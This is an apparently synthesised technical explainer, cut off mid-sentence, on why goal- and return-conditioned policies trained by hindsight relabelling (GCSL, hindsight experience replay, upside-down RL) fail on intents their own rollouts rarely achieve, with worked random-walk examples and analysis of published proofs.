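# Why intent-conditioned policies trained on their own rollouts fail for unfamiliar intents

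## How a policy learns from relabelled rollouts

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error, usually guided by a reward, which is a number that scores what it did. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy the actions of an expert performing the task. Both take human effort, because someone has to write a reward function that captures the task or operate the robot to demonstrate it. A family of methods that took shape around 2019 is designed to avoid both requirements. The agent acts, a person or a program then works out what the behaviour achieved, and the agent learns to repeat that behaviour when a user asks for that result.

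A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it is usually a neural network. An intent-conditioned policy picks actions based on both the state and an intent, which is a target given to the policy as input, such as a place to reach, an instruction in words, or a total reward to collect. A rollout is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one complete run of the policy.

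A simulated navigation task from Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, makes a convenient example. The floor has four rooms, each connecting to its neighbours. The agent starts every rollout at the same spot in the bottom-left room, steers by accelerating, and has 50 time steps. The state is its pair of coordinates. The intent is another pair of coordinates, drawn uniformly from the floor, where the agent should be standing when the time runs out. (The rooms have no names in the original, but it helps to call one spot in the top-right room the kitchen and one spot near the start the window.)

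At the beginning the agent moves more or less at random, so when told to go to the kitchen it may well end up at the window. This rollout fails the command, but it is a successful example of "go to the window", and the agent has a full record of the actions that produced it. Hindsight relabelling replaces the commanded intent (the kitchen) with one that the rollout fulfilled (the window). Relabelled imitation then trains the policy to make the recorded actions more likely under the new label. Ghosh and colleagues trace relabelling to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Their addition was to rely on imitation alone, with no reward and no expert.

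### The training loop

Their algorithm, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), repeats four steps.

1. Draw a goal $g$ from a distribution $p(g)$ and run the current policy for $T$ steps with $g$ as the commanded intent.
2. Record the rollout $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at time $t$.
3. Drop $g$ and relabel. For any time $t$ and any later time $t+h$, treat $a_t$ as the right action in state $s_t$ for an agent that has to be at $s_{t+h}$ in $h$ steps.
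4. Train the policy on all the examples gathered so far, by raising the probability it gives to each recorded action under its new label. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Ghosh and colleagues count $T(T-1)/2$ training examples from one rollout in step 3, or 1,225 for a rollout of 50 steps, so the walk to the window also teaches the agent how to reach the points it crossed on the way. In their implementation, the agent takes uniformly random actions for the first 10,000 environment steps, or 200 rollouts. After that, it always takes the most probable action under its policy. Nothing in the loop steers it towards places it has not been, and they name limited exploration as a weakness of the method.

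What a user wants from the policy $\pi$ is a high chance of ending up at the goal:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[P_{\pi_g}(s_T = g)\right]$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the policy with $g$ as its commanded intent. GCSL maximises something else. In the simplified form that Ghosh and colleagues analyse, where the final state is the only label, it is

$$J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_T,\; h = T-t)\right]$$

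where $\tau$ is a rollout and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the second quantity, with correction terms, bounds the first from below. But the two average over different things. Write $q(g)$ for the probability that a rollout of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ ends at $g$, and group the rollouts by where they ended:

$$J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) = \sum_g q(g)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, T-t) \;\middle|\; s_T = g\right]$$

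The objective now weights each goal by $q(g)$, how often the agent reached it, instead of $p(g)$, how often it was commanded. The command frequency $p(g)$ matters only through its influence on where the rollouts go. If no rollout ends in the kitchen, the kitchen's term is zero and every policy scores equally well on it. Commanding the kitchen a thousand times doesn't change this if the agent never gets there, because step 3 discards the command.

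In state $s$ with goal $g$, the policy that maximises $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ takes action $a$ as often as $a$ occurred among the recorded rollouts that passed through $s$ with the same time left and ended at $g$. If there are no such rollouts, this frequency is zero divided by zero. For their proof, Ghosh and colleagues make the policy uniformly random there. A real network will output something less uniform, depending on what it learned about similar goals. That is probably fine for a point a few centimetres from the window, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be fine for the kitchen, two doorways away.

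### Hindsight experience replay

An older and better-known method relabels in the same way but learns differently. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain the idea with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right: the shot would have scored had the net stood further to the right. Their method stores every step of the rollout under the original goal and again under one or more goals that the rollout reached. It also recomputes the reward for each, typically −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise. From these rewards it learns a value $Q(s,a,g)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The training target for that value is

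$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent then favours actions with high values.

Hindsight experience replay differs from GCSL in two ways. It keeps the failed attempt under the original goal, with a reward of −1 at each step, whereas GCSL has no negative examples. Its target also uses the estimated value of $s'$ regardless of which rollout that estimate came from, so information about the kitchen from one rollout can inform a decision in another that never got near the kitchen. Imitation copies each rollout whole, so it can't combine information across rollouts in this way.

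Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that the relabelled goals are at first simple enough for a random agent to reach and only later become harder. They also describe a task in which unfamiliar goals were no obstacle. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target string. A standard value-learning agent solved the task up to $n = 13$. With hindsight replay it solved the task up to $n = 50$, where there are about $10^{15}$ possible targets and the agent can have visited almost none of them. They conclude that, with a powerful enough network, an agent can learn to reach a goal it never observed in training. Bit-flipping is unusually easy in this respect because one rule, flipping any bit that differs from the target, works for every goal, whereas a floor plan with walls is less regular.

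Papers disagree on whether imitation improves value learning. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found that hindsight experience replay could outperform GCSL, and that adding imitation of all relabelled actions to hindsight replay made the results worse. *GCHR* (2025) adds the same imitation term to hindsight replay and credits it with stabilising learning, but argues that the term alone leaves much of the experience unused.

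### Returns and instructions are intents too

The label doesn't have to be a place. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the agent's command is a desired total reward, or return, and a time in which to collect it. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam et al., 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The algorithm fills a memory with rollouts of random actions, picks a stretch of a rollout, and adds up the reward earned there. It then trains the policy to output the first action of the stretch when the command is to earn that reward in the number of steps the stretch took. The paper lists "reach state S in fewer than T time steps" as another command of the same type.

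Srivastava and colleagues' toy environment has four states. From the start, action $a_1$ earns 2 in one step and action $a_2$ earns 1. After $a_1$ the agent can only take $a_3$, which earns −1. So in the data, $a_1$ matches the command "earn 1 in two steps" and $a_2$ matches "earn 1 in one step". If the agent is commanded to earn 2 in two steps, no recorded stretch matches, and the ratio of counts is again zero over zero. They note that this will be common with limited experience, and they rely on the network to generalise to such commands. They also note that, because their design keeps only the best rollouts in memory, the agent may no longer reliably follow commands for a low return by the end of training.

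*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that the scheme is general enough to include both reward-conditioned policies, where the desired return is the only command, and plain imitation, where the command is empty. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses upside-down reinforcement learning, GCSL and the related online decision transformers as one class of command-conditioned policies.

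When intents are expressed in words, someone or something has to describe each rollout, because no formula turns a rollout into a sentence. Schmidhuber suggested that a person could watch a robot, describe its behaviour in speech or text, and train it to map the descriptions to the behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) builds a training protocol on this idea. The agent receives a request and acts, and the teacher's only feedback is a description of what it did. The agent then treats the description as a request that its behaviour fulfilled. This works to the extent that the teacher's descriptions use the same language as users' requests. Language can also help because its parts are reusable. An agent that was told to "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and gets the description "turn right, walk to the bedroom" has failed, but it has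 learned something about "turn right" and "walk to".

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) studies a similar teacher mathematically. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher is a model that is given video of a robot's failed rollouts and selects the instruction that each one did satisfy. The robot learns from rewards rather than by pure imitation, but the labelling problem is the same. Unlike a location label, which is a fact about the rollout, a sentence label is a judgement that can be wrong, so a second query checks whether the rollout completes the new instruction, with "unsure" as a permitted answer.

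### What users request and what rollouts achieve

The requested distribution, $p(g)$ in GCSL, is how often each intent comes up in users' requests or in a test. The achieved distribution is how often each intent appears as a hindsight label in the training data. It is $q(g)$ when only final states serve as labels, and somewhat broader when every later state does. Coverage is how much weight the achieved distribution gives to requested intents.

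Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a household robot. If most requests name the kitchen as the destination, the robot should produce behaviour that ends there. If it spreads its efforts evenly across destinations, it collects "a lot of irrelevant descriptions". When the intents are returns, the mismatch is almost inevitable, because users want high scores and random play seldom earns them.

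The central claim is that relabelled imitation teaches an agent to fulfil the intents that its own rollouts already fulfil, but does not directly train its behaviour under any other intent. An agent that starts from random behaviour will therefore stay unreliable on intents that random behaviour rarely fulfils, unless exploration, generalisation or earlier training enables it to fulfil them.

Because the loop repeats, the data can expand to new places. An agent that has learned to reach the first doorway will sometimes go through it by chance, which adds the next room to the data. How far this expansion goes is an empirical question, and answering it requires care about what counts as a failure of coverage. An agent that does not get to the kitchen on request may have any of three faults.

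**Missing intent.** No rollout in the data reached the kitchen from any starting point, so the kitchen label never occurs. When someone asks the policy to go to the kitchen, it can only generalise from rollouts with other labels.

In a missing pairing, the kitchen occurs as a label, but never in a rollout that passed through the agent's current state. Suppose some rollouts go from the start into the bottom-right room and back, while others go from the start through the top-left room to the kitchen. A test then starts the agent in the bottom-right room and asks it to reach the kitchen by the familiar route through the top-left room. The data contains every leg of this journey, but no single rollout contains them all. Succeeding anyway is called compositional generalisation, or stitching. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) defines it as reaching a goal from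 a state when the two appear only in separate rollouts, and notes that a larger dataset does not guarantee it. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that GCSL may be unable to stitch unless the trainer augments the data.

**Poor route.** The data contain rollouts from this state to the kitchen, and the policy imitates them faithfully, but they are bad examples. They may be roundabout, because the objective $J$ rewards being in the right place at the end and gives no credit for getting there early. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, although they report fairly direct routes in practice. A more serious problem is that the rollouts may have succeeded by luck. Suppose a doorway has two ways on to the kitchen, a wide one that works 90% of the time and a slippery one that works 10% of the time. The current policy always takes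 the wide way when commanded to reach the kitchen, but only 10 of every 100 rollouts through the doorway have that command. The other 90 are headed elsewhere and take the slippery way. Nine rollouts of each kind end up in the kitchen, so after relabelling, the data for "kitchen" are half wide and half slippery. A policy that imitates them succeeds 50% of the time, down from 90%.

So a round of training can make a policy worse at an intent that is well represented in its data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy, and proposed a modification that does under some assumptions. More rollouts of the same sort would not have helped at the doorway, because the proportions would have stayed the same.

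## A worked example: what random behaviour does and does not achieve

A straight line is much easier to calculate with than the four-room floor plan, and it is enough to show how little a random agent achieves of what users request.

The agent starts at position 0 and takes 100 steps, each one unit to the left or one unit to the right. The intent is the position where it should be standing after the last step. At first the policy ignores the intent and picks each direction with probability 1/2. A step always goes where the agent sends it. (Except where a paper is named, the numbers in this example are original arithmetic and come from no published source.)

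To finish at position $g$, the agent has to take $(100+g)/2$ steps to the right, in any order. This has to be a whole number, so the agent can only finish on the 101 even positions from −100 to +100. All $2^{100}$ sequences of steps are equally likely, so the chance of finishing at $g$ is the share of sequences with the right count:

$$P(g) = \binom{100}{(100+g)/2} \Big/ 2^{100}$$

| Final position | Chance in one rollout | Expected number in 10,000 rollouts |
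|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 796 |
| +20 | 1.1% | 108 |
| +36 | 1 in 8,900 | 1.1 |
| +38 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.52 |
| +40 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23 |
| +60 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 0.000004 |
| +100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 10⁻²⁶ |

Finishing at +40 takes 70 steps right and 30 left, which doesn't sound like much to ask. A random agent almost never does it.

Suppose that users request each of the 101 positions equally often, and the agent collects 10,000 random rollouts. The expected number of examples is at least one for only the 37 positions from −36 to +36. The other 64 positions make up 63% of requests, but together account for fewer than two of the 10,000 rollouts on average. Collecting ten times as many rollouts extends the range only to ±40, which adds four positions.

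### What perfect imitation learns

Suppose for a moment that the data are unlimited and that the learner reproduces the recorded action frequencies exactly. Only final positions serve as labels. Bayes' rule then gives the policy that comes out of one round of relabelled imitation:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\; \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

Here $p(g \mid s)$ is the chance that the old policy, starting from state $s$, fulfills intent $g$, and $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the same chance if it takes action $a$ first. The state includes the number of steps left. The new policy raises or lowers the old policy's probability of each action according to how much that action changes the chance of fulfilling $g$.

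Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive this form for policies whose intent is a total reward in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), and Eysenbach and colleagues derive it for goals. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) had already used Bayes' rule to relate the probability of an action, given a later state, to the probability of reaching that state after the action. The formula divides by $p(g \mid s)$, so it is undefined when $p(g \mid s)$ is zero. For this reason, *GraphHCA* (2026), which applies the same rule to language-model agents, gives it only for states where the chance of success is above zero.

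The formula also shows that imitation can gain little even from plentiful data. If every action leads to the goal about equally often, the fraction is close to 1 and the policy hardly changes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example with a single choice between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks each half the time succeeds in 50% of attempts. After it imitates its successes, it picks the better option 50.5% of the time and succeeds in 50.005% of attempts. Always picking the better option would give 50.5%, so perfect imitation closes only 1% of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because imitating successes makes weak use of the data, even though the data are complete and no generalisation is needed.

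On the line, imitation does far better. Let $n$ be the number of steps left and $d$ the remaining displacement, meaning the goal minus the current position. The agent still needs $r = (n+d)/2$ steps to the right. Putting the two chances into the formula gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{right} \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-1}{r-1} / 2^{\,n-1}}{\binom{n}{r} / 2^{\,n}} = \frac{r}{n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

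For a request of +40, the first step goes right with probability 0.7. The walk is like turning over one card per step from a shuffled deck of 70 cards marked "right" and 30 marked "left". The chance that the next card is marked "right" depends on the remaining cards, but whatever the order, the agent is at +40 when the cards run out. The formula also guarantees this, because once every remaining step has to go right, $d$ equals $n$ and the probability of going right is 1.

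So the policy reaches +40 every time, although the random policy it imitates got there once in 43,000 rollouts. A request for +2 also always succeeds, even though the first step is to the right with probability only 0.51. Unlike in the two-option example, the agent chooses again after every step, and the rule responds to how far the agent has drifted.

The same rule is known in statistical physics. De Bruyne, Majumdar and Schehr (2021), in *Generating discrete-time constrained random walks and Lévy flights*, simulate random walks that finish at a chosen point, such as the path of an animal that returns to its nest. The naive method, which they call wasteful, is to generate free walks and keep the few that finish there. They instead derive adjusted step probabilities that produce only the walks that qualify, with the correct frequencies. For a walk with steps of ±1 that has to return to its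 starting point, their result is the formula above with the goal at 0. They also extend the method to any end point.

An agent trained on relabelled rollouts has to learn the naive way, by finding the rule from whatever walks it happened to take.

### Two learners with the same data

With 10,000 rollouts instead of unlimited data, there is a 79% chance that none of them finished at +40. If none did, the estimate of $p(g \mid s)$ from the data is zero, although the true value is small but positive. The agent's response to a request for +40 then depends on how the learner handles goals that are missing from its data.

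The first learner is a table with a separate entry for every combination of position, steps remaining and goal. Each entry stores how often the recorded rollouts went left and right. If an entry is empty, the learner picks each direction with probability 1/2. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the same solution for imitation without intents, using action frequencies for states in the data and equal probabilities everywhere else.

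This learner does well on any goal for which it has at least one example. If a single rollout finished at +36, the table replays it and gets to +36 every time. If several did, the table may switch between them where they cross, but every recorded action for that goal leads to a state from which some recorded rollout reached that goal. After the first round, the table covers about 38 of the 101 positions on average. For any other position, the learner walks randomly, as it did before training, so its success rate for +40 is still 1 in 43,000 unless one of the rollouts happened to finish there.

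**A linear rule.** The second learner assumes that the probability of a right step has the form $\frac{1}{2} + w\,d/n$ and fits the single number $w$. The 10,000 rollouts contain a million recorded steps, so the fitted $w$ is very close to its true value of 1/2, and the rest of the example treats it as exact. This learner reaches +40, +60 and +100, although it has seen no example of the last two and the first learner would need impractically many rollouts to see one.

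Both learners trained on the same rollouts, but the linear rule could apply examples of other goals to +40. At the start of a request for +40, the ratio $d/n$ is 40/100, or 0.4. A rollout that moves four places to the right over its last ten steps has the same ratio when those steps begin, and about 12% of random rollouts do this. The table stores the two cases as separate entries, while the linear rule treats them as the same case, so its training data already included the ratio it needs for +40.

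Whether the data has coverage therefore depends on how the data is described. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, separates coverage, which is a condition on the data, from realizability, which is a condition on the learner and means roughly that it can represent the right answer. Feature coverage is coverage of the features that the learner computes from each example. The tutorial states that feature coverage and realizability together are enough for supervised learning from a manageable number of samples, but that reinforcement learning requires a different coverage condition. The linear learner meets both conditions for supervised learning, because the ratios in its data span the whole range from −1 to 1 and the true rule is linear in the ratio.

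Somebody had to choose the ratio as the feature. A neural network given the position, the goal and the time as plain numbers would have to learn to use this ratio during training, and it might not. The experiments on fixed datasets, discussed later, include learners built to extrapolate in roughly this way.

### The second round

The agent now collects another 10,000 rollouts, this time with commands drawn evenly from the 101 positions.

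About 37% of the commands name a position in the table, and the agent goes there. These rollouts add examples of goals it could already reach. The other 6,300 or so rollouts are random walks again, with the same poor odds as in the first round. On average, they add about one new position to the table. If +40 was missing, they have roughly a 1 in 7 chance of adding it. The agent could continue this way for a very long time without seeing +60.

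The agent reaches new positions much more often if it acts randomly only at the end of an episode. Suppose the table has an entry for +36, and that on this command the agent follows the table for 90 steps and then takes the last ten at random. It finishes at +40 about once in 26 attempts, because it has already covered most of the distance. A round contains about 99 commands for +36, so it would yield about four examples of +40, and the next round could start from there. The expansion depends on random steps beyond the positions the agent already knows how to reach, as it did at the first doorway in the four-room example.

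With the linear rule, every command succeeds. The second round contains about 99 rollouts for each of the 101 positions, and the achieved distribution matches the requested one, apart from chance variation in which goals were drawn. The data now include hundreds of thousands of steps towards goals that the first round never reached, but they do not improve the agent, which was already perfect on this task.

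The second round does no harm either, though this is less obvious. The old policy in the Bayes' rule formula is now an average over all the commands that could have brought the agent to its current state, rather than a coin toss. Eysenbach and colleagues treat this averaging as a separate step before the reweighting. If an agent has gone right ten times in a row, the averaged policy goes right again with probability 11/12, because most rollouts that begin this way were headed far to the right. That is too high for a goal of +40, where the correct probability is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 30/90)$, or 2/3. The reweighting brings it back to exactly 2/3, because among the rollouts that finished at +40, every order of the steps is still equally likely.

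This doesn't always happen. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a problem with one state and two equally common tasks in which averaging and reweighting leave the policies about 13% worse than the ones that collected the data. They note that averaging is harmless when different tasks take the agent through different states and can help when the tasks call for similar actions, but it can hurt when tasks with different best actions share states. The tasks on the line do share states, but every action has a deterministic result, so a rollout that finished at +40 can't have got there by luck.

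### A request that only one string fulfils

The linear rule works because nearby goals on the line require similar behaviour, so a rollout that finishes at +38 gives the learner some information about how to reach +40. In many tasks, goals are not related in this way.

Suppose the agent types ten characters, choosing each at random from 30 symbols, and exactly one string fulfils the request. There are $30^{10}$ possible strings, so each attempt has a chance of about 1 in $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ of success. Over 10,000 rollouts, the chance of typing it at least once is about 1 in 59 billion. At a million attempts per second, the agent would take almost 19 years on average to succeed.

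Bayes' rule still gives an answer in principle. Typing the correct first character raises the chance of success by a factor of 30, so perfect imitation with unlimited data would always type it, and then the second, and so on. But the agent can't learn this from its data, because a string with nine correct characters and one wrong one fulfils some other request, or none, and its label doesn't record how close it was. No quantity like $d/n$ moves steadily towards the target, so a smooth rule fitted to the labels of other strings can't be extrapolated to it. A second round makes no practical difference, because the agent types randomly again and samples only another 10,000 strings from a vast number of possibilities.

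The form of the request matters here. Suppose the request spells the string out, and the learner treats it as ten separate instructions, one per position. Each of the 300 combinations of position and symbol then occurs in about 333 of the 10,000 random rollouts. The learner can learn that "q in third place" means typing q third, and the same for every other symbol and place. It can then type a complete string that is missing from the rollouts, even though they are the same ones as before. Hindsight replay could solve the bit-flipping task for the same reason, since the goal there was the target string itself.

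If the request is an opaque name for the string, or a sentence that describes what the string does, the agent has nothing to copy. Nguyen and colleagues tested a task of the second kind. Their agent reads an English request to modify a word and has to type, character by character, a regular expression (a compact pattern for finding and replacing text) that makes the change. A request such as "replace all n with c" doesn't spell out the expression, but it has parts that recur in other requests. This makes the task less hopeless than the one-string example, provided that the agent produces enough valid expressions to learn what the parts mean.

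### Missing data and poor generalisation

Whether a goal's absence from the rollouts matters depends on the learner. The table fails on +40 both because the data lack an example of that goal and because the table does not generalise from examples of other goals. Adding one rollout that finished at +40 would fix the table's behaviour on that request, and so would replacing the table with the linear rule.

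Failure on unfamiliar intents doesn't by itself distinguish between the two explanations. Changing the data and the learner separately helps to tell them apart. If the same learner succeeds after someone adds rollouts that fulfil the intent, the data were at least part of the problem. If a different learner succeeds on the old data, the old data contained the information needed and the first learner didn't use it. For the one-string request with an opaque name, only adding rollouts can work, unless the learner has knowledge from another source.

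Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly argue that a learner can use rollouts with low total rewards to learn how to earn high ones, if the set of policies it can represent is small and suitably structured. The linear rule works this way, and it is reasonable to hope for the same in many problems, but this depends on the pattern in the data continuing beyond the data.

Another of their examples shows how badly that can go. The agent makes one important choice at the start and then collects rewards for the rest of its $H$ steps. After the better choice it can earn 1 per step, but the policy that collects the data earns this with probability only 0.1 at each step. After the worse choice it can earn 0.5 per step, and the same policy earns this half the time. The environment is deterministic. Because the data-collecting policy so rarely earns the reward after the better choice, modest totals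 come mostly from the worse one. By their formulas, a total of 1 is 2.5 times as common after the worse choice as after the better one, and a total of 5 is about 98 times as common.

A learner that fits this trend and extends it to higher totals will favour the worse first choice more and more strongly, even though any total above $H/2$ is possible only after the better one. The data-collecting policy earns such a total with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, so for any long task the rollouts that would correct the trend will almost certainly not appear. A table that chooses at random for totals it has not seen would make the better first choice half the time, while the learner that generalises smoothly would almost never make it.

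## What proofs assume about coverage

Several papers prove results about relabelled imitation for whole classes of tasks, beyond the line and the typing task. The guarantees among these results all require some condition on what the rollouts achieve. Usually one particular step of the proof uses this condition, and that step determines what the result implies for a user who requests something the agent has never done.

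### A lower bound on reaching goals

The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove for GCSL is, in full:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps. The term $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the new policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that collected the data, over all states, goals and remaining times. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions. $C$ contains the terms that don't depend on $\pi$. As long as $\pi$ stays close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, raising $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ raises a lower bound on $J$.

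The proof has two steps. The first replaces $J$ with a surrogate that averages over rollouts of the old policy, because the new one hasn't collected any yet:

$$J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g),\; \tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid g)}\big[\mathbf{1}[s_T = g]\, \log \pi(\tau \mid g)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_T = g]$ is 1 if the rollout reached its commanded goal and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(\tau \mid g)$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces the rollout when commanded $g$. The $\alpha^2$ term accounts for this replacement. The second step removes the indicator and counts every rollout under the goal it reached. This adds a log probability for each failed rollout. Log probabilities are never positive, so the total cannot increase and is still a lower bound.

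The proof shows that the inequality still holds when relabelled failures are included, not that the agent learns anything from them. Ghosh and colleagues also estimate how much these failures loosen the inequality. If $P$ is the chance that a rollout misses its commanded goal, the surrogate equals $(1-P)$ times the relabelled objective, plus a gap. The gap closes as $P$ falls to zero or as failed rollouts become more like successful ones. For an untrained agent, $P$ is close to 1. Their limit on the gap is small then too, but only because it also contains the factor $(1-P)$, which shrinks the useful term, the one with the relabelled objective, just as much.

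Coverage matters even before relabelling. The surrogate weights each goal $g$ by $p(g)$ times the old policy's success rate on $g$. If the old policy never reaches the kitchen, the kitchen gets zero weight here too. Two new policies that differ only in whether they reach the kitchen on request therefore have the same $J_{\text{GCSL}}$, although their true performance differs by $p(\text{kitchen})$. The bound holds for both. If anything, it is lower for the better policy, because $\alpha$ is a maximum over all goals and a policy that reaches the kitchen must act differently from the old one. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the old policy needs a non-zero probability of reaching a goal. They consider this reasonable because convergence proofs for other reinforcement learning methods assume similar exploration.

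The bound can be uninformative even when coverage is complete. On the 100-step line, perfect imitation changes some action probabilities from 1/2 to 1, so $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the penalty is 9,900. $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ can rise by at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69. The theorem's lower bound on the new policy's success rate is therefore below −9,800, even though the policy always succeeds.

The second theorem handles this case much better. It assumes a deterministic environment and a $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with full support, meaning that every possible action sequence has a nonzero probability. If $\pi$ is within $\delta$ of the policy that maximises $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ at every state, goal and remaining time, then $J(\pi)$ is less than $\delta T$ below the best achievable value. Perfect imitation is therefore optimal, since $\delta = 0$.

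Full support requires only nonzero probability, so a random walk that finishes at +100 once in $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rollouts satisfies it. The condition that is hard to meet in practice is that the error must be at most $\delta$ "at every state, goal and remaining time". The table learner with no example of +40 has $\delta = 1/2$, so the theorem guarantees only that its value is at most 50 below the best, which is uninformative when values run from 0 to 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues object that a trainer cannot estimate a worst-case error of this kind from data. The training loss is an average over the examples in the data, so it can be very low while the policy is wrong about every missing goal.

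### Relabelling as matching two distributions

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* derives GCSL differently, by treating training as matching one probability distribution to another. This makes it easier to see where the requested goals drop out of the derivation.

The data come from an actor $\mu$ that picks actions without regard to any goal. Let $\rho_\mu(s,a)$ be how often the actor is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $p^+_\mu(s^+ \mid s,a)$ be the distribution of states $s^+$ that it visits afterwards. The target distribution is

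$$\rho_\mu(s,a)\; p^+_\mu(s^+ \mid s,a)$$

so every training goal is a state from the actor's own future. At test time, by contrast, the goal comes from a distribution $p(g)$ that is fixed in advance. The distribution that has to match the target is

$$p(g)\; \rho_\mu(s)\; \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

GCSL minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how badly the second distribution predicts samples from the first. A line of algebra splits this divergence in two:

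$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{KL}\big(p^+_\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p\big)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,s^+}\big[\text{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s, s^+)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, s^+)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu(a \mid s, s^+)$ is how often the actor took action $a$ in $s$ when it went on to reach $s^+$. The second term is the imitation loss, averaged only over goals that the actor reached. The first term measures how far the goals reached from each state differ from the requested ones. It doesn't contain $\pi$, so training on these data can't reduce it. Collecting new rollouts with the updated policy may change it, but nothing in the loss favours a decrease.

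The paper also considers a second distribution, built from the states and actions that $\pi$ produces when commanded $g$. The commanded goals then do affect the solution, because the policy's behaviour under them has to fit the target. Optimising for this fit requires learning values, and the paper shows that hindsight experience replay, with its rewards of −1 and 0, minimises a related objective. It warns against treating an agent's own rollouts as optimal demonstrations, since a relabelled action is certain to be optimal only for reaching the next state. In the paper's experiments, imitation helped a value learner only when it was limited to actions that the learner estimated would bring the agent closer to the goal.

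In the first round, the actor can fairly be described as disregarding goals. In later rounds it follows commands, so $\mu$ has to represent an average over all commands.

### How a round of imitation can lower performance

Eysenbach and colleagues analyse this average. Let $\beta(a \mid s, e)$ be the policy that collects the data under commanded intent $e$. Relabelled imitation first merges these policies,

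$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e \beta(a \mid s, e)\; p(e \mid s)$$

where $p(e \mid s)$ is the chance that an agent in state $s$ is following command $e$. It then reweights the merged policy by Bayes' rule, in favour of actions that tend to fulfil the intent.

The paper proves that the reweighted policy is at least as good at $e$ as the merged policy. It also calls this an apples-to-oranges comparison, because when someone commanded $e$, the agent used $\beta(a \mid s, e)$, which may have been much better than the merged policy. A round of training helps only if reweighting improves performance at $e$ by more than merging reduced it.

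Besides the counterexample with the 13% loss, they give one with three actions and three tasks. In a simplified version, only action $x$ can complete task A, while task B succeeds 30% of the time with $x$ and 40% of the time with $y$ (both percentages are theirs). The policy starts out optimal, taking $x$ for A and $y$ for B, and the trainer commands each task half the time.

In 100 rollouts, the agent takes $x$ 50 times and $y$ 50 times. Fifteen of the $x$ rollouts and 20 of the $y$ rollouts fulfil B. After relabelling, the data for B contain both, so the new policy takes $y$ for B only 20/35 (57%) of the time. This makes $x$ more common in the next round, and the decline continues.

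| Rounds of training | How often the policy takes $y$ for B | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 0% | 30% |

Every round produces over 30 examples of B per 100 rollouts, so poor coverage isn't the problem. Eysenbach and colleagues stress that the problem is in the distributions themselves, and that neither a larger dataset nor a more flexible network removes it.

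They also found the effect on a small navigation map with two goals, one of which they commanded nine times as often as the other. They computed each update exactly, with no sampling error. The policy learned a near-optimal route to the frequently commanded goal but not to the other one, because the merged policy mostly headed for the first. (They counted the steps to the goal, which GCSL's own objective ignores.)

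Their correction undoes the merging. The trainer fits a second policy $\pi_N(a \mid s)$ to the same actions without any labels, which estimates the merged policy. The agent then acts according to

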